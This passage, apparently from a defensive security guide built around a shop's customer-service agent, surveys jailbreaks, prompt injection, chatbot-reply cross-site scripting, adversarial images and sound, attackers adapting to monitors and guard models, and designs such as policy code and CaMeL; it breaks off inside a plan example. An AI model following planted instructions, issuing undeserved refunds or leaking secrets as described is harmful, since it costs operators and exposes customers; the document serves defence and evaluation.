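| Qwen-Image-Edit | 88.8 | 96.1 |
| Seedream 4.5 | 93.2 | 93.7 |

Drawing the request helped most against the two editors that were better at refusing typed requests. Across all 1,054 pictures, drawn requests succeeded 70.3% of the time on GPT Image 1.5 and 80.9% on Nano Banana Pro. These rates include failed or mildly harmful edits that got past the safeguards. Counting only valid and seriously harmful edits, the rates are 52.0% and 70.6%.

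An attacker can also spread a request over several messages. *LLaVAShield* (2025) describes splitting the goal into individually harmless sub-questions and replacing sensitive words with pictures. *Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attack in Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Das, Jawad and colleagues, 2026) tests a three-message attack that begins with an innocent question about a picture, moves into fiction, and ends by referring to a forbidden request that appears only in the picture. The attack succeeded 77.3% of the time on GPT-4o, 82.3% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 91.5% on LLaVA-7B, a small open model.

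Those models are old, and the scoring favored the attacker. Two judge models rated each reply's harmfulness from 1 to 5, and a 4 from either one counted as a success. *MT-JailBench* (2026) found that the choice of judge substantially changes the measured success of multi-turn jailbreaks.

Longer conversations and more pictures don't always help the attacker. Choi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-Turn Adaptive Prompting Attack on Large Vision-Language Models* that simply adding pictures can make an attack easier to refuse, because an openly harmful picture triggers the model's defences. Their method did better by deciding at each step whether to include a picture. *APort Vault* (2026) reports that, in a test of payment agents, extra turns raised the number of successful attacks using forged receipts from 1 in 2,184 attempts to 112 in 2,183. Other techniques gained little or nothing.

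### Reviewing the whole output

A check works best after the reply is generated, when it can examine the conversation, images and reply together. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026) proposes checking both the request and the answer, since a harmless-looking request can still produce a harmful answer.

Das and colleagues cut each reply into short pieces, had three models score each piece, and blocked the reply if any score was too high. This can catch one bad paragraph in a long answer, but it can miss harm that appears only when the pieces are read together. Each additional score also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each model wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces and the errors are independent, a harmless ten-piece reply receives 30 scores and has a 26% chance of being blocked (1 − 0.99³⁰).

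The check also has to read any words inside generated pictures. *TYPO* (Xie, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) sent a Gemini image model 400 harmful requests in two forms, asking once for text and once for a picture containing the text. The model complied more often when asked for a picture, by 43.8 percentage points on average.

Pictures without words can be harder to judge. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, tested filters on generated pictures that combine two harmless things, such as a syringe and white powder, into something offensive or harmful. The filter built into Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, caught none of them. The best filter that examined the picture caught 53%, and one that read the typed request caught 83%. Together, the two caught 92%, but the published accuracy figures imply that they also rejected about 35% of the harmless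 pictures.

Instructions to a model involve a similar trade-off. When Palaskar and colleagues changed Gemini 1.5's instructions for handling sensitive requests, it refused fewer of the borderline requests it should have answered (10.4%, down from 62.4%), but also fewer unsafe requests (53.9%, down from 90.8%).

The kettle shop can avoid part of this trade-off because its agent has a narrow job and can decline any subject other than the shop's products and orders. To make the kitchen picture, ordinary software can paste a photo of the kettle onto the customer's photo, so no model has to interpret what he drew there. If the shop shows the picture only to him, he may get a screenshot that embarrasses the shop, but other customers won't see it on the shop's website.

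### False promises

In December 2023, a visitor to the website of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, told its chatbot to agree with anything the customer said and to describe every answer as a legally binding offer. He then offered one dollar for a new Chevrolet Tahoe, and the chatbot accepted. The dealership took the chatbot down and did not sell him the car. No court ruled on the exchange, but the visitor would probably have lost. A buyer generally can't enforce an offer he knows is a mistake, and this buyer had dictated the terms himself.

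Jake Moffatt, by contrast, asked Air Canada's chatbot an honest question about reduced fares for bereaved travellers after his grandmother died in November 2022. The chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. It also linked to a page where the airline stated that it did not give the reduction after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied in time, but the airline refused.

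In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it and loses money as a result. Air Canada had suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. Air Canada had to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

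Both cases depend on what the customer could reasonably believe. A customer could reasonably believe that an airline gives refunds within 90 days, but not that a new car costs a dollar. *Moffatt* shows how a tribunal may reason, but it is a small-claims decision that does not bind other courts, so it doesn't settle the law even in Canada.

Some legislatures have since barred defendants from blaming the AI. Under a Utah law in force since May 2024, a company accused of violating consumer protection law can't use as a defense that generative AI made the statement. A California law in force since January 2026 prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. Neither law makes every chatbot promise binding. In a Chinese case reported in January 2026, a chatbot gave a user wrong information about a university and promised him 100,000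 yuan if the information was wrong. The Hangzhou Internet Court held that the promise did not bind the company that ran the chatbot. Companies that run customer service agents can't rely much on this decision, because the case involved a general chatbot and a promise unrelated to the company's own prices or refund rules.

An operator can prevent false prices from taking effect by making binding offers only through its price system:

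```
Model asks      the price of a kettle for this customer
Price system    creates offer 90412: 40 euros, valid until Friday
Chat window     shows offer 90412 in a box filled in by the software
Checkout        accepts offer 90412 and ignores prices in the conversation
```

The model can still write that the kettle costs one euro, but nobody can buy it at that price. Code can also compare every amount in a reply with the amounts the price system returned, and hold back the reply if any amount doesn't match. This check catches "1 euro" but may miss "almost free".

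A price system alone would not have helped Moffatt, who paid the correct fare because of a false statement about a later refund. A link to the correct page wasn't enough to protect Air Canada. For policies such as refund rules, the software can display the approved text itself, so that the customer doesn't depend on the model's summary.

### Replies that a browser runs as code

A chat window is usually part of a web page, and a web page can contain code that the browser runs. If the page doesn't treat the model's reply as plain text, an attacker can get the model to write code that runs in the browser of anyone who opens the conversation. This is a form of *cross-site scripting*, an attack on websites that is much older than chatbots.

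In August 2025, researchers at the publication Cybernews disclosed such a flaw in Lena, Lenovo's support chatbot. According to ITPro's *Flaw in Lenovo’s customer service AI chatbot could let hackers run malicious*, they needed a single 400-character prompt. They began it with an ordinary question about a laptop, then asked for the answer in HTML, the language of web pages, and insisted that the chatbot show a picture. The instructions for the picture contained the code.

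When the researchers asked for a human representative, the representative's browser opened the stored conversation, ran the code and sent the researchers the representative's session cookie, which keeps a user logged in. The Cybernews report, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, describes this as a possible way into Lenovo's customer support platform. An attacker with the cookie might have read customers' chats without a password. Lenovo confirmed the flaw and secured its systems. *Lenovo's Customer Service AI Chatbot Got Tricked Into Revealing Sensitive Information* (Fisher, 2025) reports no sign that attackers had accessed customer data.

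The severity of code injected into a chatbot's replies depends largely on whose browser runs it, since an attacker gains little by running code in his own. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in December that the security firm Pen Test Partners had injected HTML into the replies of train operator Eurostar's chatbot. CX Today's *Eurostar's Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* explains that the code ran only in the session of the person who had entered it, and that Eurostar had fixed the flaw before the disclosure. The chatbot also had no access to sensitive customer data.

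An attacker gains much more if the code reaches a bank customer. Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* describes a demonstration in which researchers hid code in a payment reference or in white text in a PDF invoice. When the victim uploaded the invoice and asked the bank's assistant to add the payee, the assistant's reply contained the code, which took over her session. She only had to ask for help with an invoice, whereas the bunq attack required the victim to fall for a false request.

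Asking the model not to write HTML is a weak defence, because an attacker can try to talk it out of that rule. The page should instead treat every reply as untrusted text and encode it, which means replacing the characters that have a special meaning in HTML:

```
Model writes                    The kettle is <b>in stock</b>
Page inserts it unchanged       browser shows "in stock" in bold
Page encodes it first           browser shows the characters <b> and </b>
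```

Encoding makes the browser display code as harmless characters. If the operator wants bold type and links, the software can allow those and remove everything else. Both the staff console and the customer's window need this protection, since Lenovo's customer and its representative opened the same conversation. If some code still gets through, browser rules can block unexpected scripts, and a cookie setting can stop scripts from reading the session cookie. Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Too-Trusting Lenovo Chatbot Could Have Let Hackers In* (2025) also lists minimum permissions among the recommended controls.

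Files need the same care as replies, because an attack through a file can work without a model generating anything. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8349* (2025) records a flaw in the Tawk live chat program that let someone upload a PDF containing code, which ran in the browsers of other users who opened the file.

### Planted material in advertisements and product listings

The kettle shop may also use a model to write a product listing, an advertisement and a marketing e-mail from a supplier's photos and data sheet, customer reviews and web pages. Anyone who can write to one of those sources may be able to influence what the model writes. A supplier could plant an instruction to call its kettle the safest on the market, and a fraudster could add a link to a fake warranty page. A false fact planted in a source could also end up in the copy.

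The evidence for such attacks is thin. It comes mostly from tests of single components, which don't show how often planted material survives from a supplier's file to a published advertisement. Google found hidden business recommendations on web pages, which shows that some people are attempting these attacks but not how often they succeed.

The image editors that Hou and colleagues tested followed instructions drawn into a picture, so a mark on a supplier's photo might change the finished advertisement. However, the text field was empty in those tests. A marketing system would normally supply its own instruction, which could weaken the effect.

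Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-image-2 to merge pairs of harmless pictures, chosen because the combination would be offensive or otherwise unsafe. The model produced the unsafe picture in about two thirds of 510 tests. One pair, milk and a banana, can produce a sexual innuendo. A grocery shop could easily put those two products in one advertisement without an attacker's involvement.

A reviewer should approve each generated page or e-mail before publication. The reviewer should see the finished version exactly as customers will, next to the source material, with new claims and links marked. Facts such as the price, voltage and warranty should come from the product database, and code can reject links to unknown websites. A watermark doesn't show whether a generated picture is fit to publish.

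If a shop rewrites 5,000 listings and a person spends two minutes reviewing each, the review takes about 167 hours, roughly a month's work, and people who approve thousands of nearly identical texts start to miss problems. The shop could review every advertisement, every mass e-mail and any listing that makes a new claim about safety or health, and check only a sample of the rest. It also needs a quick way to withdraw a faulty listing, though it can't recall an e-mail that customers have already received.

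## Filters and training that make the model harder to attack

An operator can screen or alter what customers send before the model processes it, choose a model whose developer has trained it to resist attacks, and check what the model writes. These defences make an attack less likely to work but don't change what the agent can do. The measured reduction in successful attacks depends heavily on the test used.

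### Scanning and altering images

The operator can look for instructions in a photo by running a text recognition program on each upload and passing the words to a classifier, a small model trained to tell ordinary text from injected instructions. This should catch an instruction to approve a refund written on a slip of paper. The program has to scan the image as the model will receive it, because some hidden text appears only after the image is shrunk. For a PDF, the operator can also compare the extracted text with the words visible on the page. Words that appear only in the extracted text of a receipt are suspicious.

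The scan fails if the recognition program misses faint lettering that a model such as Gemini 3.1 Pro can read. The classifier also has to handle the writing in honest photos, and it can't identify attacks just by looking for instructions. A kettle's label may say not to immerse it in water, while an attacker's note may only claim that the courier has already confirmed the damage.

An adversarial perturbation contains no words for a filter to detect, but it depends on precise pixel values, which the operator can alter. Yang and colleagues, who built CrossMPI, tested five defences that alter these values. They optimised the attack images on one open model, then showed them to that model and four others. The table gives the lowest and highest attack success rates across the five models, in percent.

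| Defence | Everyday scenes | ImageNet photos | Photos containing text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | 5–25 | 17–39 | 13–35 |
| Rotation by up to 15 degrees | 10–23 | 22–35 | 15–32 |
| JPEG recompression | 6–13 | 17–19 | 7–25 |
| Extra answers from cropped views | 0–53 | 7–72 | 0–55 |
| SmoothVLM | 0–1 | 1–4 | 2–10 |

Without a defence, the attack succeeded on everyday scenes at least 90% of the time against every model. SmoothVLM cut the success rate to under 5% on two of the three image collections, but on the third, photos containing text, the rate reached 9.8% for one model.

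### Voting over damaged copies

SmoothVLM comes from Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models Against Patched Visual Prompt Injectors*. It makes several copies of a picture, blacks out a random share of the pixels in each, runs the model on every copy and takes the majority answer. Yang and colleagues used five copies with 20% of the pixels masked. For a perturbed photo of an intact kettle, the result might be:

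```
Copy       1         2          3         4         5
Answer     intact    cracked    intact    intact    cracked

Majority   intact, by 3 votes to 2
```

Suppose masking defeats the attack in any one copy with probability α. The vote over *N* copies then defeats it with probability

```
P = Σ C(N, k) αᵏ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵏ      for k from ⌈N/2⌉ to N
```

*k* is the number of copies in which the attack fails, ⌈*N*/2⌉ is half of *N* rounded up, and *C*(*N*, *k*) counts the ways to choose *k* copies out of *N*. With five copies and α = 0.8:

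```
3 copies right    10 × 0.8³ × 0.2²  =  0.2048
4 copies right     5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2   =  0.4096
5 copies right         0.8⁵         =  0.3277

0.9421
```

The vote raises the protection from 80% to 94%. But if α is only 0.4, the same calculation gives 32%, which is worse than the 40% from a single masked copy. Voting therefore helps only if masking breaks the attack more than half the time.

Sun and colleagues designed SmoothVLM against adversarial patches, which can change a small area of the picture by any amount, as a sticker would. On two open models, it cut the success rate of these attacks to between 0% and 5%. Patches they built to survive SmoothVLM's masking rarely worked. But they acknowledge that the method remains vulnerable to perturbations spread over the whole picture, which CrossMPI uses. Yang and colleagues designed their images to withstand rotation, scaling, blur and noise,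 but not masking, so their low figures for SmoothVLM apply to an attacker who did not expect it.

The defence also takes more computation, since Sun and colleagues recommend 10 to 20 model runs per picture. The model recovered the original meaning of an attacked picture in only 67.3% to 95% of cases. The mask could hide a crack a few pixels wide, and then an honest customer would lose her refund. Voting is simple only when there are few possible answers. For free text, Sun and colleagues had a second language model judge whether each answer matched the attacker's goal, which a shop would not know in advance. The shop could instead ask the model a yes-or-no question, such as whether the base is cracked, and count the votes.

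Masking probably does little against written instructions, because a sentence stays legible when a fifth of its pixels are missing.

### Checking sound against a transcript

Chen and colleagues, who built AudioHijack, tried a similar approach on sound. They distorted each clip slightly, for example by filtering or resampling it, and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. An attack should be more fragile than ordinary speech and so produce a larger change. But the detector was little better than guessing. Given one attack and one harmless clip, it would score the attack higher less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

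Masking some of the audio tokens worked better, scoring 71% to 85% on the same measure. But the detector still missed 21% to 36% of attacks when it was set to flag an equal share of harmless clips.

Chen and colleagues did not test comparing the proposed tool call with a separate transcript. Their closest test was asking the attacked model to check its own answer. This wrongly flagged only 4% of harmless cases, but it missed most attacks, including almost all of those that made the model refuse or claim to hear nothing, because such answers look like ordinary failures.

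A separate transcription program should do better, but it also makes mistakes with accents, bad phone lines and mumbled order numbers. A shop could compare only the type of action and the amount, so that one mistranscribed digit in an address doesn't block a call.

### Why fixed tests overstate protection

Many published defences look good because their inventors tested them on a fixed set of known attacks, which don't adapt to the defence. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) instead uses a second language model as the attacker, which revises its prompt after each reply. This attacker writes ordinary conversation, so a filter that looks for garbled text won't detect it.

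In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues applied adaptive attacks to 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Original evaluations had found attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The researchers, several of whom worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used automated attackers and also ran a competition with over 500 participants. In one set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all.

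Nasr and colleagues give two reasons why testing a defence on a fixed set of attacks is misleading. These sets are small, so a defence can learn their particular patterns without learning to recognise attacks in general, and attackers look for attacks that the set leaves out. A spam filter that misses unfamiliar spam is still useful, but a customer service attacker who finds one reliable way to obtain refunds can keep using it.

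The attackers in this study had advantages that a customer lacks. Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not what breaking it would cost. In their tests of filters, the automated attacker also received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, whereas a customer in a shop's chat window sees only the reply. A defence that costs 100 euros to break may be good enough to protect a 40-euro refund, but only if the attacker can't reuse the successful attack or sell it to others.

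Defence researchers have started to adopt the stricter standard. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) assumes an attacker who knows everything about the defence except secret credentials. It also requires the agent to finish the user's task, so an agent fails if it spots an injection in a kettle's product review but doesn't answer the customer's question about the kettle.

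Tests with adaptive attackers are still hard to compare because the attackers vary in strength. On 80 scenarios from a standard collection, an existing automated attack succeeded in 2, while the attacker in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) succeeded in 6 with 25 queries to the model.

### Training the model

Adversarial training shows a model attacks during training and teaches it to give the right answer anyway. In its strongest form, the developer builds new attacks against the current version of the model at every step:

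```
choose θ to minimise the average, over training examples, of

      the largest  L( F(x + δ, p; θ), y )  that any allowed δ can cause

where δ is allowed if  |δᵢ| ≤ ε  for every i
```

θ stands for the model's parameters and *y* for the correct answer. The other symbols mean the same as in the earlier formula for perturbed photos. The inner search looks for the small change that hurts the model most, and the outer one adjusts the model so that this change does less damage. If the inner search takes ten steps, training needs roughly eleven times as much computation.

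Nasr and colleagues point out that training on a fixed set of precomputed attacks has repeatedly failed in image recognition, and that only searching for new attacks during training gave meaningful protection. Even this method protects only against the kind of attack used in training, so a model trained on tiny pixel changes is not protected against a handwritten note beside a kettle in a customer's photo. An operator that uses a closed model also has to rely on the model's developer to do the training.

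For written injections, another language model can do the inner search. *CoER* (2026) trains an attacker and an agent against each other. The attacker plants text in the results of tool calls and can respond to what the agent did earlier in the same task. When an attack fails, the agent's reward still depends on whether it completed the user's task, so it can't do well by refusing everything. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) trains a separate attacker for each model it evaluates, because an attacker trained on the undefended version might miss weaknesses specific to the defended one.

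Developers also train models to rank instructions by their source. The operator's instructions usually come first, followed by the user's messages, and text from documents and tools should have no authority. Training examples include deliberate conflicts between these sources. For example, if a retrieved review tells the agent to cancel an order, the model earns a reward for summarising the review and leaving the order alone. This training addresses what *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls "instruction boundary collapse", in which a model treats untrusted content as a command.

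Meta SecAlign, one published method of this kind, allowed 2% of attacks in a standard fixed test but 96% against Nasr and colleagues' adaptive search. Many successful attacks on such defences presented the planted text as if it came from a higher-ranked source. Methods that change only the model's input, such as marking the trusted text or repeating the user's request after the untrusted content, did equally badly, with failure rates rising from as low as 1% to over 95%.

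Ranking also can't settle every case in a refund conversation. The customer is entitled to ask for a refund, and the agent is supposed to use the customer's photo as evidence. Text in that photo can influence the decision without being an instruction, for instance by describing damage that the photo doesn't show.

### Guard models and output filters

An operator can add a guard model to a rented service because it requires no change to the main model. But the guard model is also a neural network, and an attacker can search for input that gets past both models at once. Nasr and colleagues tested four guard models that read text. Their automated attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% against the fourth.

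Many of the successful injections looked like routine business notes. A guard strict enough to stop them would also stop many honest messages, which make up nearly all the messages a shop receives. Nasr and colleagues still consider such guards worth having, because they block unsophisticated attackers and are easy to install.

A guard that accepts images or sound can examine the photo, the typed request and the reply together, so it may detect harm that only the combination reveals. But it may also share the main model's weaknesses. If both use the same image encoder, one perturbation could mislead both. A guard from a different model family is therefore the better choice, though it helps less against written instructions, which transfer between models more easily than perturbations do.

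An output filter written in ordinary code can be much harder to beat if the operator knows exactly what must not get out. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations, in which an automated attacker tried to extract secrets over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 leaked all three secrets within ten rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also leaked all three but took longer. A filter that checked each reply in code before delivery let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

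A shop can use this kind of filter to catch replies that contain an internal refund limit or an access key, but not to catch undeserved refunds, because a reply confirming one reads the same as a reply to an honest customer.

### Monitoring the model's attention

The best detector in Chen and colleagues' tests examined the model's internal attention rather than the sound or the reply. As a model generates each token, it gives every part of its input a weight that determines how strongly that part influences the result. AudioHijack works partly by shifting weight from the user's request to the altered recording. The researchers subtracted the weights on the request from those on the recording, throughout the network, and trained a simple classifier on the differences.

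| | Attacker unaware of the monitor | Attacker prepared for it |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that the monitor caught | 93% | 69% |
| Flags that were right | 98% | 90% |

The prepared attacker pulled the model's attention less strongly. The attack success rate fell by at most ten percentage points, while the share of attacks the monitor missed rose from 7% to 31%.

The share of flags that are correct would also be far lower in a call centre, where few calls are attacks. If half the clips in the test were attacks, a 98% share implies a false-alarm rate of about 2%. Among 10,000 calls with 10 attacks, the monitor would then flag about 9 attacks and 190 legitimate calls. Operators also need access to the model's internal values, which most rented models don't provide.

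### What developers report in 2026

Commercial models have improved quickly, and developers now publish results against adaptive attackers. One of Anthropic's system cards (safety reports that accompany new models) includes such tests for coding, computer use and browsing, and a live bug bounty that pays outsiders for successful attacks. Anthropic also tested its browser extension against an attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment.

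The figures below come from Anthropic's system cards, as reported by VentureBeat, *Prompt Injection Robustness*, Digital Applied (2026) and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Computer use | 1 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
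| Claude Fable 5 | Coding | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0% |

Computer use is the closest match to customer service that accepts photos, because the model works from pictures of the screen. Results from different system cards aren't always comparable. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment, yet the newer Opus 4.8 has an attack success rate of 2.09%. A harder test is a more likely explanation than a weaker model.

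The number of attempts matters because a model's weaknesses are uneven. If every attempt on Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance of success, attacks would succeed in 98% of computer-use scenarios within 20 attempts (1 − 0.822²⁰). The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, so attacks kept failing in some scenarios and succeeded easily in others. An average rate is therefore a poor guide to how often attacks would succeed against a particular shop's instructions and tools.

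OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that both models resist indirect injection better, but that Mythos 5.1 was relatively weak at rejecting claims of authorization it could not verify. In customer service, such a claim could be a customer saying that a manager has already approved a refund.

Strong attackers still succeed. In the November 2026 study of agent swarms, Gemini 4 Argon was the strongest attacker and the most robust defender. It resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries, but only 66% at the largest budget.

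The kettle shop can limit the number of attempts in its own chat. If it accepts at most three photos per claim and passes the case to a human representative after the first flagged one, an attacker learns little about how its filters react. The attacker can still rent the same model and practise on it elsewhere, so the limit protects the shop's filters better than it protects the model behind them.

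## System designs that limit what a deceived agent can do

Filters and training make each attack less likely to succeed, but an attacker can often try again. If every attempt has the same probability *p* of success, at least one of *n* attempts succeeds with probability

```
P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

50 attempts at 5%     1 − 0.95⁵⁰  =  0.92
 3 attempts at 5%     1 − 0.95³   =  0.14
```

A filter that stops 95% of attacks will therefore probably fail against someone who can try 50 times. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so one failure doesn't change the odds of the next attempt succeeding, but this is only roughly true. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, tested a planted instruction that a small open model followed about half the time. They estimated a 99.6% chance of success within ten independent tries, but 93.6% if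 the attacker kept resending the same text, because identical attempts tend to succeed or fail together. An attacker who learns from each refusal can do better than the formula predicts.

The operator can also limit how much an attacker can gain from a successful attack. Suppose the refund tool pays whatever amount the model writes, and the attacker asks for 2,000 euros. If he stops after the first payment, the operator's expected loss is the probability of success times 2,000 euros.

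| Refund tool | 50 attempts at 5% | 3 attempts at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Pays the 2,000 euros requested | 1,846 euros | 285 euros |
| Pays at most the 40 euros that the kettle cost | 37 euros | 6 euros |

Ordinary code enforces the cap, so it holds even if every attack on the model succeeds, but it doesn't limit the number of attackers. A group with 1,000 accounts, each with its own kettle order and three attempts, could expect about 5,700 euros. The shop therefore also needs a daily ceiling on all automatic refunds, above which claims wait for a person. An attacker could use up that ceiling and delay honest customers' refunds, but the shop's daily loss from automatic refunds would not exceed it.

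### Tools that act only for the verified customer

A badly designed refund tool lets the model fill in the customer, the amount and the destination of the money. A safer tool accepts only an order number, and the software supplies the rest:

```
Model writes      refund(order 7731)

Software adds     customer 58213      from the login session
                  40 euros            from the order record
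                  the card used       from the payment record
```

If the order belongs to someone else, the software refuses the call. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes the same principle for loyalty discounts. The customer's tier comes from a signed login token that the model can't alter. The model supplies the order quantity, and a rule then checks it. In the Aegis tests, giving the model only query access to customer records also stopped callers from talking their way past authentication.

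Least privilege also applies to what an agent can read and how long its access lasts. An agent that answers questions about kettles, for example, should have no access to past complaints. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends short-lived credentials limited to one task, and payment limits enforced by the payment system itself. It also gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring approval before it sends a reply doesn't stop it from reading sensitive records, which might leak another way.

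The operator can also hide tools from the model. If the rules would always block a tool, AWS's software removes it from the list the model receives.

Narrow permissions can still combine to allow an action that nobody approved. In another of OpenAI's examples, an agent that pays invoices notices that a subscription is about to lapse and renews it. The supplier and the amount are both permitted, but nobody authorised the agent to enter into a new contract.

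### Rules enforced in code

The model can propose any tool call, but a separate program can decide whether to run it. Amazon has offered such a program to all its cloud customers since March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). It blocks every call that no rule allows, and a prohibition overrides a permission. The kettle shop's rules might be:

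```
Allow    a refund if the order belongs to the logged-in customer
         and the amount is no more than the price paid
Forbid   a refund more than 30 days after delivery
Forbid   a second refund on the same order
```

*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls rules that exist only in a model's instructions "Pretty Please" policies, and advises against them wherever a stricter mechanism is available. The 30-day limit is easy to write as code, but code can't easily check whether a photo shows a crack, so a model or a person still has to judge that.

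Code enforces a rule reliably even when the rule is wrong. AWS gives an example in which a customer must be both a gold and a platinum member to get a refund, so nobody qualifies. AWS's software finds such contradictions by mathematical analysis, but it can't determine whether the shop intended a 30-day limit or a 60-day one.

Whether to allow an action sometimes depends on what happened earlier in the conversation. FORGE, the system presented in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, records every message, tool call and result, along with what may have influenced each one. One of its rules blocks an email to an outsider if the email depends on both untrusted text and secret data, but not if it depends on only one of them. AWS has since added rules that cover a sequence of actions, which it announced in August in *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* (2026).

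In tests with three commercial models and simulated customers, agents completed 81.5% of airline tasks with FORGE's checks and 74.7% without them. In retail, the figures were 87.4% and 86.3%. The gains came mainly from tasks in which FORGE had blocked an action, because the agent received the reason and could correct its mistake. But Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on airline tasks fell from 82.5% to 81.0% with the checks. A typical check took less than a millisecond.

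*Sapien* (2026) describes a system that also tells the agent which part of a call broke which rule. This helps the agent recover when the customer is honest, but if the agent passes the explanation on, a dishonest customer may learn what to claim next.

The simulated customers in the FORGE tests were not attackers. Some of the airline rules depended on the reason a customer gave for cancelling, so a customer who falsely claimed to be ill, as in the CRAFT attacks, could satisfy such a rule. Code can check whether the customer bought insurance, but the airline has no record of the customer's health. The airline could ask for a doctor's note, but a customer could forge one.

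### How strict the checks need to be

Aljumaily and colleagues compared four levels of checking in a simulated workplace with 12 tools, such as email, files and machine settings. They first counted how many of 33 disguised attacks each level would let through. The disguises included extra email recipients and lookalike web addresses. They then ran simpler attacks that did not adapt to the checks on an agent using the open model Qwen2.5-7B.

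| Check on each tool call | Disguised attacks admitted, of 33 | Attacks that succeeded with Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 86% |
| Only certain tools allowed | 27 | 67% |
| Simple checks on the arguments | 18 | 21% |
| Stricter checks on the arguments | 6 | 22% |
| Permissions limited to the user's task | 1 | 8% |

With the strictest checks in place, the model still proposed the attacker's action in 84% of cases, so nearly all the protection came from the code. The attacks that succeeded all aimed to put a false statement in a report the agent was allowed to write. A refund for an intact kettle is similar, because the agent is allowed to give the refund and only the reason for it is false.

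The models and the set of tasks are small, so the percentages are a weak guide to how a commercial service agent would perform. The results still suggest that a shop that tests only ordinary attacks could miss the advantage of stricter checks. The simple and stricter checks performed almost equally against ordinary attacks, but the simple checks let through three times as many disguised ones.

### Keeping untrusted content away from the tools

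Rules become easier to write if the model that reads untrusted input can't call tools. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the principle that once a model has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences, and they describe six ways to build this into an agent.

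| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Get the wrong permitted action chosen |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside content | Change the contents of a planned call, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Make the answer for that document wrong |
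| Dual model | One model reads but has no tools, while another uses tools but sees only labels for the stored results | Change a stored result |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a short program in advance, and software runs it on the untrusted data | Change the data that passes through the program |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the customer's message once the model has turned it into a request | Influence the request itself |

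For a shop's chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest the action selector and context minimisation. Suppose a customer asks for a quote on a car and tells the model to offer a huge discount. With context minimisation, the model turns the message into a database query for current offers, the software deletes the message, including the demand for a discount, and the model writes its reply from the query result alone.

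They also consider a filter that accepts or rejects each message as a whole according to its subject, so a customer can get a forbidden request through by attaching it to a genuine question about furniture. Allowing only requests on an approved list is stricter, but it turns away honest customers whose problems nobody anticipated.

The example shop in Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' paper doesn't let its chatbot retrieve product reviews, which removes an important route for planted instructions. A shop that does use reviews could have a separate model without tools read each one. The paper's design patterns limit what an injection can achieve, but the agent can do fewer things as a result. The paper discusses this trade-off case by case and doesn't give a single figure for it.

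### CaMeL

Google DeepMind researchers published the best-known version of this separation, CaMeL, in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A second, quarantined model extracts information from untrusted content but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.

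Suppose a customer asks the shop to send her latest invoice to her accountant, whose address is in a PDF she has uploaded. The plan might be:

```
order    =  latest order of this customer            source: shop records
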